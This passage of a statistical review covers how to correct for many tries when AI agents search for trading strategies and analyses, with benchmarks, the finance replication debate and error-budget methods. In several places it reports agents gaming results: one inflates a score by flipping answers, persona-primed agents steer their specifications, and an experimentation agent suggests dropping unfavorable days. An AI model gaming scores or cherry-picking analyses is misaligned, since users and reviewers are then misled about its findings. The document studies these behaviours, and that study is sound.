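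Zhang reports about two dozen campaigns, including the failures. In one, the model used 40 trials on S&P 500 index options, and no rule passed discovery. In another, none of 120 ways of managing an open trade clearly beat leaving it alone. Two findings met their campaigns' standards. Stocks with an unusually large share of trading away from public exchanges had lower returns afterwards, and the day's biggest losers tended to recover after market-wide crashes. The second finding came from a campaign meant to test whether such moves continue, so it was less clearly planned in advance. Zhang doesn't present either finding as a trading strategy.

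The gates also missed several problems the first time:

- An overnight rule passed validation with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but 56% of its payoff came from the rise of the index itself. Zhang now subtracts the market's effect from rules of this type.
- Four out of 232 simple rules passed a discovery period in which prices mostly rose. Some bought after a 20-day fall and others after a 20-day rise, so the condition itself carried no information.
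- Two candidates failed at doubled costs although nobody had measured the real costs. In another campaign, Zhang used up the holdout before measuring them.
- A betting-market rule used trading volume from the period it was predicting, the leak described in the first section.
- The file that defined the QQQ rule had disappeared when the holdout was due. Zhang rebuilt it and checked that it reproduced the earlier results before opening the holdout.

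### Systems that report success

Other teams report agents whose strategies continued to work on later data. The most impressive figures come from *AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent designs models that predict US stock returns over the next half hour. The agent can change only settings, while fixed code controls the data and scoring. The models trained on data from 2010 to 2019, and the agent chose between them using a slice at the end of that period. In 2021–2025 the resulting strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 2.15, or 2.50 when it adjusted its positions for market volatility. A stricter test, which set every parameter from past data only, gave about 2.0.

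Guo and colleagues don't report how many models the agent tried, and they don't deflate the result. Selection luck is still unlikely to explain it. On average, the best of 100,000 independent, worthless rules would have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.0 over five years, and the agent didn't use those years to choose between models.

Trading costs and leaks raise more serious doubts. The simulation charges 0.02% for trading, and a strategy that acts on half-hour predictions may trade so often that slightly higher costs would remove much of the profit. The team also acknowledges that only the operators' discipline keeps the test period sealed. In an earlier version of the system, an agent introduced a leak by writing a measure that divided the volume traded so far that day by the whole day's volume, which nobody knows until the market closes. A second agent reviewed and approved the code, and a person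 found the mistake only after the scores looked too good. Guo and colleagues then restricted the agent to approved operations, much as Gencay and Zhang did.

Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) also report success in *EVOQUANTLAB*, and they do check whether luck in the search could explain it. They compare the search's best score with the best scores from equally large searches on shuffled data. Like White's Reality Check, this shows how high the best score would be expected to be by chance alone.

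They also took the best signal from each of five agent systems, including their own, and measured it on later data in the Chinese and US stock markets. Performance fell in all ten cases, and the average Sharpe ratio dropped from 3.2 to 0.7. Their own system's signals had the highest later ratios in both markets, but the later periods lasted only about 15 weeks, so each ratio has a standard error of about 1.9, much larger than most of the differences between systems. The portfolio results for stocks also leave out trading costs.

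### Benchmarks on later periods

Three larger comparisons used later or longer periods but didn't discount their results for the number of tries. *AutoAlphaBench* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models about 100 tasks in each of several settings, with about five backtests per task. The agents had to find factors that predict stock returns. The later data ran from January 2023 to September 2026. The average Sharpe ratio was lower on later data than during development in all 26 sets of tasks with complete figures.

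The average fell further when agents chose their own topics (from 2.24 to 0.81) than when each task came with a research direction (from 2.39 to 1.52). The number of backtests was nearly the same in both cases, so the number of tries doesn't explain the difference. Agents that chose freely often pursued the same ideas, and strategies based on one idea can all fail together. Three quarters of the proposals from Anthropic's Opus 5.5 concerned liquidity, or how easily investors can trade a stock, and the model's average fell from 2.22 to −0.06.

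More searching also helped in one experiment by Deng and colleagues, in which four models chose the version with the best development result from a growing list. Going from two versions to ten raised the quality score on later data from 20.9 to 26.4 for Opus 5.5, and by 5 to 7 points for the other three. Inflated development scores can't explain this gain, because it was measured on later data. It does combine better choices with better candidates, since the later versions had benefited from feedback on the earlier ones.

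*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 3,042 Chinese stocks, in 38 runs at different levels of reasoning effort. In each run, a model could evaluate at most five strategies on data from 2022 and 2023, then had to submit one to be tested on sealed data from 2024. Thirteen of the submitted strategies made money, and only one beat the market, by 1.4 percentage points.

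Much of the shortfall in *Quant-Arena* may reflect idle cash and trading costs rather than overfitting. In 35 of the 38 runs, the strategy kept on average less than half its money in stocks, in a year when the market rose 17.1%. The strategies also had to pay trading costs, which the comparison return ignored. The results look much worse than those in *AutoAlphaBench*, where 35 of 36 combined portfolios beat an index of smaller Chinese companies, but the two benchmarks measure different things.

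Qian and colleagues also compared each model's best run with feedback to its best run without it. Feedback raised scores by 10.4 points on the research years but only 5.7 on the sealed year, 2024, which is a better sign of overfitting. The 2024 return improved for four of the nine models. The sealed year may also become a weaker test over time, because a public leaderboard publishes scores based mostly on 2024, and teams that submit repeatedly can use that year to choose between strategies. The leaderboard's top entry is a private strategy from Einsia AI, the company behind the benchmark.

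In the third comparison, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) retested trading agents designed by people. Their paper, *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, introduces FINSABER, a framework that covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that were later delisted. FinMem, one of the agents, had a published Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla over about six months. Rerunning it on the same months gave 0.93 with one OpenAI model and 0.40 with another. Over the longer period, on randomly chosen stocks, FinMem averaged −0.25 and a second agent, FinAgent, averaged 0.09, while buying and holding the same stocks gave 0.32. Neither agent earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market explained.

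| Project | Tries | Later or longer data | Correction for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gencay | 18 to 102 | 4 or 9 years | Deflated Sharpe ratio, from a full log |
| Zhang, QQQ rule | Thirteenth run | 6 months | For the shortlist only |
| AQuA, Guo and colleagues | Not reported | 5 years | None |
| EvoQuantLab, Yang and colleagues | Hundreds | 10 to 15 weeks | Comparison with searches on shuffled data |
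| AutoAlphaBench, Deng and colleagues | About 5 per task | 3.7 years | None |
| Quant-Arena, Qian and colleagues | Up to 5 | 1 year | None, but a cap on tries |
| FINSABER, Li and colleagues | No new search | Up to 20 years | None |

Trading agents rarely correct for the number of strategies they try. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) reports that none of the agents it discusses raises its acceptance threshold as its trials accumulate. One uses a fixed t-statistic threshold of 3, which Harvey, Liu and Zhu proposed for journals.

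### Why trading is noisier than most machine learning

With five years of data, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.45, and many profitable trading rules have a Sharpe ratio no larger than that. On a test with 5,000 questions, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/5000}$, or about 0.4 percentage points, while a machine-learning search can gain several points in total.

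A trading rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has an expected result 1.1 standard errors above zero after five years. By comparison, suppose a new model is truly one point more accurate than the old one, both answer the same 5,000 questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. If each model's accuracy has a standard error of 0.42 points, the standard error of the difference is $0.42 \times \sqrt{2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.19$ points, so the gain is more than five standard errors. The trading rule would need about 110 years of returns for its expected result to be as many standard errors above zero.

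Selection luck therefore does more harm in trading than in benchmark testing. Over five years, luck alone makes the best of 100 independent, worthless rules look more than twice as good as the rule in this example. If 100 equally accurate models answered 5,000 questions and their errors were independent, the best would look about 1.1 percentage points more accurate than it is. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the overstatement would be about 0.3 points.

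Short histories make this much worse. Dehkordi and colleagues had 139 days of test data and had logged 545 trials when they evaluated their planned strategies. The threshold for one strategy was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, and none of their strategies came near it.

Recording returns more often barely reduces the error in a yearly Sharpe ratio, because the error depends mainly on the number of years. But a strategy that makes many separate bets can have a much higher ratio, since its gains and losses partly cancel. A half-hourly strategy like AQuA's could therefore reach 2.0, which is 4.5 standard errors above zero after five years, while confirming a real profit from a slow strategy may take decades.

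A machine-learning researcher can split one collection of examples at random, so a lower score on the sealed part points to overfitting. But a later market period differs from the earlier one in more than random noise, because interest rates change and other investors copy profitable trades until the profit disappears. When a rule's Sharpe ratio falls from 1.69 to 0.18, some of the drop may come from picking a rule that was lucky and some from a real profit that ended, and one later period isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

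Machine-learning searches that select candidates on very few examples can be as noisy as trading. In Hu and Tang's question-sorting loops with 16 questions, the smaller model's real gain was about 1.1 standard errors, the same as for a trading rule with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 after five years.

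## What counts as a try when an agent does the searching

The deflated Sharpe ratio, Bonferroni's correction and the Reality Check all depend on knowing what else the researcher tried. Nikolopoulos objects that this is often impossible in machine learning. A research agent seems to make the problem worse, because it can run hundreds of small checks that nobody watches.

Miscounting the trials in a search often does little damage, and the most serious mistake is to treat the whole search as a single test. With five years of data, a researcher who runs 1,000 independent trials but logs only 500 sets the threshold for the best Sharpe ratio at 1.37 instead of 1.46. A researcher who runs 20 and reports only the winner sets it at zero instead of 0.85. Even a million independent trials would raise the threshold only to about 2.2, as long as later candidates don't build on the scores of earlier ones.

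### Tries that a count can miss

A score belongs in the count if it came from the selection set and could have changed which candidate the researcher reported. A run that crashes before producing a score doesn't count, because it could not have been selected. A run that the agent stops early because its first scores look poor does count, even if the agent deletes it. If the agent trains one design with ten random seeds, reporting the best score counts as ten tries, while reporting the average counts as one try with a smaller error.

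One entry in a log can also cover many tries, because a single script can loop over a hundred settings and print only the best. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps people analyze A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on random groups of users. One user asked the agent whether any seven-day period had a statistically significant result. A 28-day test contains 22 seven-day periods. Even checking only the four non-overlapping weeks would give a change with no effect a 19% chance of looking significant.

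Parallel runs are easy to leave out of a count of tries because most of them are discarded. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that starts four agents and continues with the best one, then twice more splits the surviving agent into four and keeps the best. Each branch gets about 6% of the total compute, and the search discards nine of the twelve branches. Someone who read only the surviving agent's history would miss about 54% of the search, measured by compute.

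A new project's log doesn't include earlier projects on the same data. Dehkordi and colleagues sealed the prices from January to July 2026 for their study of news and stock returns. But five of them had already written a paper on news reactions whose data overlapped those months, so they knew some overall patterns before they designed the new test. They disclose this, but they couldn't have converted that knowledge into a number of trials.

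An agent can also inherit tries from its training data. Suppose its training data covers the 316 published factors that Harvey, Liu and Zhu counted, and it starts with the one that did best on the price history it is about to use. If all 316 were worthless and independent, that factor would still have a t-statistic of about 2.9 on average, and the agent's log would show only one trial. Better logging would not remove this selection bias, but testing on prices from after the papers were published would.

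### When a thousand tries are really a few

Counting every run can also make a correction too harsh, since most edits produce something close to an earlier candidate. López de Prado and Lewis (2019), in *Detection of false investment strategies using unsupervised learning methods*, estimate the effective number of independent trials by grouping those with similar returns:

1. Compute the correlation $\rho$ between the returns of each pair of trials, and convert it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Identical returns have a distance of 0 and exact opposites a distance of 1.
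2. Sort the trials into groups with k-means, a standard method for putting nearby items together. Repeat this for different numbers of groups.
3. For each trial, measure how much closer it is to its own group than to the nearest other group. Keep the number of groups that gives the clearest and most even separation.
4. Try to regroup the trials in any groups that are less distinct than average.
5. Combine the returns within each group into one series and compute its Sharpe ratio. The number of groups replaces $N$ in the threshold formula, and the variance of their Sharpe ratios replaces $V$.

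The encyclopedia article *Deflated Sharpe ratio* lists other methods, including hierarchical clustering, which it recommends for a "conservative lower bound" on the number of trials. But using a lower bound is lenient, because assuming fewer trials lowers the threshold a result must pass.

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 rules, in 20 families of 50, on five years of monthly prices, and the best rule has a Sharpe ratio of 1.8. If all 1,000 rules count as independent trials, the threshold is about 1.46, and the best rule fails the usual 0.95 cutoff for the deflated Sharpe ratio. If each family counts as one trial, the threshold falls to about 0.85 and the rule passes.

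Neither count is quite right, because members of a family also differ by luck. At a correlation of 0.9 within each family, a rule's private error is 0.32 of the total, as in the first section. The luckiest of 50 private errors averages 2.25 standard deviations, which adds $0.32 \times 2.25 \approx 0.71$ standard errors to each family's best score. Choosing the best of 20 families adds about 1.79 more. About 100 independent trials would produce the same total of 2.50.

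| How the 1,000 rules count | Threshold | Deflated score of the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent trials | 1.46 | 0.76 |
| 20 families, with luck inside each family | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 20 independent trials | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Grouping fails badly when an agent raises its score in small steps. One agent in the first section flipped one answer at a time, so consecutive versions differed by at most one answer in 1,000. Clustering would put neighboring versions in the same family and might find only a few families in the whole run. Yet the agent's score was inflated by 20 points, about 16 standard errors. The effective number of trials measures how varied the candidates are, but not how much the agent learned from the scores.

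### Eight agents and five groups of ideas

Research agents seem to produce families of similar candidates. Cai and colleagues ran eight copies of one agent separately on a programming problem, and the runs stopped improving at scores ranging from 68.3 to 100.0. To see why, the researchers took up to 51 submissions from each run, rewrote each as a description of its method, and asked a language model which of two methods was more like a third. They used the answers to map the submissions, with similar methods close together.

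The submissions fell into five regions, which Cai and colleagues call idea basins, and each agent mostly stayed in one. Across five tasks, the maps agreed with 85% of the comparisons that the researchers had held out when drawing them, compared with 50% by chance. On a separate shape-packing task, clearing the chat history sometimes let an agent leave its basin. Three of the four new branches moved no farther than a typical step between submissions, but the fourth moved 43 times as far and reached a better score. Hundreds of refinements within a basin may therefore add little to the effective number of trials, while a single fresh start can add a new family of trials.

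Five isn't a measured effective number, though, because k-means draws as many regions as the researcher requests, and a second mapping method gave blurrier boundaries. Similar ideas also don't guarantee similar errors. Conversely, Mania and colleagues found that quite different image models often fail on the same pictures, so two basins may count as less than two independent trials. Many of these tasks also have an exact score for a fixed problem, such as how tightly the shapes fit, so there is no selection luck to correct. The experiment shows how narrowly agents search, but a correction would need the correlations between their scores on noisy data.

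### Which of 1,620 trials belong in the count

Dehkordi and colleagues kept the most complete record of any trading study described here. After evaluating their planned strategies, they explored the results further, and the number of tries in their ledger grew from 545 to 1,620. They used the larger number to deflate the results of the strategies from that exploration. Tripling the count raises the yearly threshold only from about 4.1 to 4.6.

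Most of these trials were not backtests. Some measured how well a model's forecasts ranked the day's stock moves, some measured how many important news days a filter caught, and others measured a model's training error. The threshold formula requires the variance of Sharpe ratios, which can't be calculated from these scores, so the team used the theoretical variance of a single Sharpe ratio instead.

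A try should count even if its score isn't a Sharpe ratio. The forecast that best ranks a day's returns also tends to be the one that would have made the most money that day, so selecting on one score partly selects on the other. But the data that produced the score matters more than its unit. The team chose its filters and models on 2025 prices and looked at 2026 prices only after fixing the analysis. Choices made on 2025 data can't inflate a 2026 result through lucky selection, so deflating the planned strategies by all 545 tries was stricter than necessary. Counting only the dozen strategies and benchmarks in the main results would set the threshold at an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 2.2.

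The choice of count didn't change the verdict. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 after costs and a deflated score of 0.024. Even if it had been the only strategy tried, its score would have been about 0.87, still below 0.95.

The count made more difference in the exploratory work. The team looked for conditions under which its signals were stronger, and some of the resulting strategies had Sharpe ratios as high as 6.8 on the last 59 trading days of 2025. The standard error over so few days is about 2.1. The best of 75 worthless strategies, one for each combination of model and condition tested, would have an average Sharpe ratio of about 5.0, and the best of 1,620 would average 7.0, so 6.8 looks ordinary under the larger count. Of the eight combinations that passed the team's selection rule, five changed sign in 2026, and every tradable version lost money after costs.

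Even this ledger doesn't contain every look at the data. Before the team designed the exploratory study, its AI research assistant had examined two of the statistics on the 2026 data, and the results shaped the study. Dehkordi and colleagues disclose this, but an undisclosed look of the same kind would be hard to detect afterwards.

### Choices that only one version of the data would prompt

Sometimes a researcher runs only one analysis, but it should count as more than one try. This happens when the researcher makes reasonable choices after seeing the data and would have made other choices if the data had looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this a "garden of forking paths" in 2013.

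Suppose a researcher tests a useless drug on men and women, looks at the averages, and runs a significance test only on the sex with the larger difference. A complete log contains one test, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5%. But the researcher chose the more extreme of two results, so the true rate is $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$. The researcher has hidden nothing and may not think of this as a search.

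In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus money for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' work and rejected both of the agents' papers. One reviewer, David Africa, wrote that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices", and he thought the agent had hand-picked the five main traits it studied.

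Yet when Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code, they found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had dropped attractive claims when tests contradicted them and settled on negative results. The agent whose paper Africa reviewed dropped its planned main finding after one early test, and a later experiment overturned the claim that replaced it. A full list of its experiments can't show which paper it would have written if those tests had come out differently. The complaint comes from one reviewer of one paper, who had worked on the question and knew an AI had written the text. But it shows that a complete record doesn't settle whether an agent chose its claim to fit its data.

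### Whether AI analysts search for the result they want

AI analysts disagree even when nobody asks for a particular answer. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large US index fund. The estimates varied considerably, partly because the agents measured the same thing in different ways, such as trading volume in dollars or in shares. A person who ran all 150 and published one would have made 150 tries, though each agent's log would look like an ordinary study. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) tested four language models and found that conclusions also depend on the model and the persona in the prompt.

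Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measured how such a persona affects a search. They chose four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. For each question they gave 20 agents a short statement of one belief and 20 others the opposing belief, and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 specifications, in ten rounds of ten, and then reported one. (A specification is a full set of choices about what to measure, whom to include and which model to fit.)

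In the first round, the two groups' results were nearly identical. The gap grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when each agent chose its final report. On immigration, the gap between the groups reached 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views that had analyzed the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real link to welfare attitudes, the groups' results still differed by 0.008, compared with 0.020 on the real data.

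Reviewers couldn't reliably detect the selection by reading the reports. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160, and the figures above cover only those. In 31 of 40 sampled reports, most of the human experts on the panel found no major error. Because the experiment required exactly 100 specifications, it shows how agents steer a search and choose from it, but not how often they would stop as soon as a result became significant.

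Explicitly asking an agent for a supportive result can change its verdict more than its estimates. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers ran each agent 20 times with an instruction to select, among defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis, and 20 times without it. With the instruction, the share of significantly negative estimates, which supported the hypothesis, rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex. Both changes were within the margin of error, but Claude Code's usual verdict on the hypothesis reversed.

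Codex changed its verdict less often, from 3 supportive runs in 20 to 5. But five runs, compared with one before, used a rule that counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two main estimates was significant. If the estimates are independent, this rule nearly doubles the chance of a false positive without adding an entry to the log.

Requests like this also occur in ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* reports that, in a number of sessions, its agent suggested removing days with unfavorable readings. Some users got the agent to comply by asking for valid reasons to exclude a date that kept their result from reaching significance. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

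### What a log can and can't settle

People who defend counting reply that an agent's tries are much easier to count than a human researcher's, because software can record every candidate, score and choice, while a person rarely writes down every abandoned idea. Miao and colleagues argue that AI makes forking paths easier both to search and to audit.

They use such records to judge a result without knowing how many analyses its author tried. Agents with opposing and neutral beliefs generate thousands of specifications, and reviewers remove those with major errors. The m-value of a reported result $t_0$ is then

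$$m = 2\min\{P(T \le t_0),\; P(T \ge t_0)\},$$

where $T$ is the result of a specification drawn at random from those that remain. If someone picks one acceptable analysis at random, $m$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If someone runs 200 and reports the most extreme, $m$ averages about 0.005, whether or not a log exists.

On the immigration question, the reference set of 4,392 specifications cost about $100. Of the analyses that human teams reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random choice. Selective reporting could explain the excess, but so could a difference in methods, because about a fifth of the human specifications used methods absent from the agents' set. An unusual analysis may also be the best one, so a low m-value is a reason to ask why the author chose that analysis.

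Another advantage of agents over people is that a researcher can rerun the same agent many times on data shuffled to remove any real effect, much as Nikolopoulos runs a trading pipeline on artificial prices. The share of these searches that end in a reported discovery estimates the false-positive rate of the whole procedure. That estimate accounts for the forks, because the agent makes new choices each time it sees new data. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 200 searches would cost about $340 and measure a 5% rate to within about 3 percentage points either way. Running an agent for days would cost far more.

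Neither the log nor the rerun covers what people do around the agent. A user can restart an agent after poor results, rewrite its instructions, or show only one of several projects. Kirgis and colleagues raise this problem with AI-written papers that pass blind peer review, because a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions give an 88% chance of at least one, even if every agent's log is complete.

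## How strict the tests should be and what strictness costs

Even when we know how many tries lie behind a result, we still have to decide how much evidence to require. A stricter test accepts fewer false discoveries but also rejects more true ones. Finance researchers have argued for a decade about which mistake their field makes more often. Anyone who builds a research agent faces the same tradeoff when deciding which changes the agent may keep.

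### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the chance that a group of tests produces at least one false discovery. The false discovery rate is the average of $V/R$, where $R$ is the number of discoveries and $V$ is the number that are false. The ratio counts as zero if there are no discoveries. A search that makes 20 discoveries, one of them false, fails by the family-wise standard even though 95% of its discoveries are true.

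Suppose an agent tests ten changes and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.03, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If it tests each change at the 5% level, it keeps five. Bonferroni's correction limits the family-wise rate to 5% by requiring a p-value of at most $0.05/10 = 0.005$, and only two changes meet that threshold.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k \times 0.05/10$, then keeps the results with the $k$ smallest p-values.

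| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.030 | No |

The other four fail by wide margins, so the procedure keeps four changes. If all ten were worthless, we would expect $10 \times 0.02 = 0.2$ of them to have a p-value below 0.02. Four did, so roughly $0.2/4$, or 5%, of those four should be false positives.

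This procedure is valid when the p-values are independent or positively dependent (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026, *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*). The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction is valid under any dependence, but it divides every limit by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1{10} = 2.93$. In this example it keeps only one change, fewer than Bonferroni does.

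### What a higher hurdle costs

A t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of years of data, so a trading rule with a true yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs $(2/0.6)^2 \approx 11$ years to reach a t-statistic of 2 on average. After 11 years, the rule still has only a 50% chance of passing a test that requires a t-statistic of 2, because its result is as likely to fall below the average as above it.

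| Hurdle | Years until the average reaches it | Years for an 80% chance of passing | Chance of passing after 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 22 | 50% |
| 3 | 25 | 41 | 16% |
| 3.78 (Bonferroni, 316 tests) | 40 | 59 | 4% |

*On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) measures the downside of strict tests over a whole search by simulation. Each simulated search had 40 rules, five of them truly profitable, and 322 days of returns. One method adopted the rule with the best Sharpe ratio. The other also required a rule to pass four tests, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95, and adopted nothing if every rule failed. The table shows adoptions per 100 searches, based on 400 searches at each signal strength.

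| Average t-statistic of a good rule | No tests: good / worthless | Four tests: good / worthless | Good rules lost per worthless rule avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 41 / 59 | 1 / 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.44 | 76 / 24 | 5 / 0 | 2.9 |
| 2.87 | 99 / 1 | 60 / 0 | 39 |
| 5.74 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | – |

The last column shows how much a worthless rule would have to cost, relative to what a good rule earns, for the tests to be worth using. The ratio is about three in the second row and 39 in the third.

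Rejecting candidates at random would also reduce the number of false adoptions, but on average it would not change the share of adoptions that are false. In the second row, the tests cut that share from 24% to zero, with about 19 rules adopted, so they do select better rules. The evidence is much weaker in the first row, where only about seven rules passed the tests in 400 searches.

Tests can also be too strict by mistake. In simulations based on real prices, Zheng at first applied the tests to total returns rather than returns above the market's. The market's swings hid the rules' own profits, and the deflated Sharpe ratio rejected every good rule, even those with an average t-statistic of 4. After the correction, the search adopted a good rule of that strength 98% of the time. Someone who saw only the rejections might have concluded that the candidates were poor.

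### The replication dispute in finance

Supporters of strict tests can point out that published or marketed profits often shrink. In 2016 David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tracked 97 published predictors of stock returns beyond the period their discoverers had studied. Returns were 26% lower than in the original data between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) attributes roughly half of the decline to data mining and half to investors who traded on the published findings.

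Practitioners' backtests hold up worse. Antti Suhonen and colleagues (2017) studied 215 strategies marketed by investment banks and found that the Sharpe ratio fell by a median of 73% between the backtest and live trading. Thomas Wiecki and colleagues (2016) examined 888 algorithms from Quantopian, an online platform where users wrote and tested trading rules. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios, and later performance fell further short of the backtest for algorithms whose creators had run more backtests.

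The Quantopian figure exaggerates how useless backtests are, because some of the later periods lasted only about six months. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.7, even those true ratios would explain only about a fifth of the variation in six-month results. The link between more backtesting and a larger shortfall is better evidence of overfitting.

In 2020, Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang published the most pessimistic replication. They rebuilt 452 predictors, and 65% failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. At a hurdle of 2.78, which allows for multiple testing, 82% failed. These failure rates depend heavily on how much weight very small companies, or microcaps, receive. Microcaps make up 60.7% of stocks but only 3.2% of the market's value, according to *Pockets of Replicability (Post#5)*. Many original studies weighted every stock equally, while Hou, Xue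 and Zhang weighted stocks by market value, which gave microcaps little influence.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion and show which choices account for the difference. (Kelly and Pedersen also work for AQR, an investment firm.)

| Cumulative change to the method | Share of predictors that replicate |
|---|---|
| Hou, Xue and Zhang's result at 1.96 | 35% |
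| Longer data, 15 more predictors, different portfolios | 55.6% |
| Exclude predictors the original studies didn't find significant or didn't test this way | 61.3% |
| Measure the return beyond what market exposure explains | 82.4% |
| Apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction | 75.6% |

The biggest increases come from how the researchers built the portfolios and what they counted as a return. Jensen and colleagues, for example, divide stocks into thirds rather than tenths and cap the weight of the largest companies. The choice of return matters for strategies such as buying stocks that move less than the market and betting against those that move more. In theory, this strategy has a raw return near zero or below and shows a profit only after adjusting for market exposure, so a raw return of zero isn't a failed replication.

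Correcting for multiple tests lowered the replication rate by about 7 points in Jensen and colleagues' study, while a similar correction lowered it from 35% to 18% in Hou, Xue and Zhang's. A stricter test rejects more results when many of them only just passed the ordinary threshold.

The two sides also mean different things by replication. In *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, Chen and Zimmermann (2022) followed the original methods as closely as they could for 207 predictors and got t-statistics close to the published ones. They add that the original papers had shown clear significance for only about 26% of the strategies Hou, Xue and Zhang tested. A predictor can therefore replicate under its original method but fail under one that gives less weight to microcaps.

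Chen and Zimmermann then estimate how much selective publication inflates returns. They write a measured t-statistic as a true value plus an error with a variance of 1. If the true values are normally distributed around zero with variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate of a true value from a measured $t$ is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\right)t.$$

Published results fit a $\sigma$ of about 3, so the average correction is only 10%. More elaborate models give average corrections of 10% to 15% and a false discovery rate of about 6% or less.

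One direct argument against a higher t-statistic hurdle uses the estimates of Harvey, Liu and Zhu, who proposed raising it. They estimate a false discovery rate of 8.8% at a hurdle of 1.96, 5% at 2.3 and 1% at 3. But on the same estimates, 81% of the results between 1.96 and 3 are true, so raising the hurdle to 3 discards about four true predictors for every false one.

These rates depend on the assumed distribution of true values, which published t-statistics alone can't confirm, as López de Prado and Fabozzi prove. Two other kinds of evidence avoid that problem. Returns just after the original data ended fell by only 26%, with a standard error of about 10 points, so publication bias could account for anything from none to almost half of published returns. Researchers have also tested thousands of accounting signals without filtering the results. In one set of 18,113 strategies, 30% had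 a t-statistic above 2 in either direction, compared with 5% expected by chance. That set gives microcaps full weight, but a similar experiment that weighted stocks by value still found 10% to 20%.

The latest paper in the dispute is Chen and Welch's *What Useful Alphas?* (2026). Andrew Chen, who co-wrote the defense of published predictors, still holds that the predictors were real but now concludes that investors have traded away most of the profits. The table gives the median monthly return of about 200 predictors before trading costs.

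| Period | All stocks | Without microcaps |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| After 2005 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Chen and Welch estimate how much of the remaining variation is real with the same shrinkage formula. The variance of measured t-statistics is $1+\sigma^2$, so $1 - 1/\text{variance}$ is the real share. It was about 90% in the original studies. After 2005, without microcaps, the variance was 1.09 and the real share only 8%. The best predictor's return of 0.66% a month shrinks to 0.06%. (The formula pulls returns towards zero. Pulling them towards the median return instead would leave about 0.12%.)

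A stricter test of the original data wouldn't have prevented this disappointment. More than a third of the 207 predictors had t-statistics above 4, and nobody can tell from a high t-statistic whether a profit will last once other investors know about it.

### An error budget for a search with no planned end

Bonferroni's correction and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure both require the total number of tests, which is unknown if an agent runs indefinitely. A fixed hurdle can be applied without that number, but false positives still accumulate as the agent runs more tests. *Beyond Prompting* (2026) describes an agent that searches for stock-return factors and uses a t-statistic hurdle of 3 to allow for thousands of implicit regressions. About 2.7 of every 1,000 worthless factors would still pass.

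In 2008 Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error as a budget:

1. Choose a target false discovery rate, such as 5%, and a small starting budget.
2. Before each test, use past results to set a significance level no higher than the remaining budget.
3. Subtract that level from the budget.
4. If the p-value is at or below the level, report a discovery and add a reward to the budget.
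5. Continue with the next idea for as long as the search runs.

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, builds a version called LORD into a system for AI scientists. It sets the level of test $t$ at

$$\alpha_t = \gamma_t W_0 + (\alpha - W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j < t} \gamma_{t-\tau_j},$$

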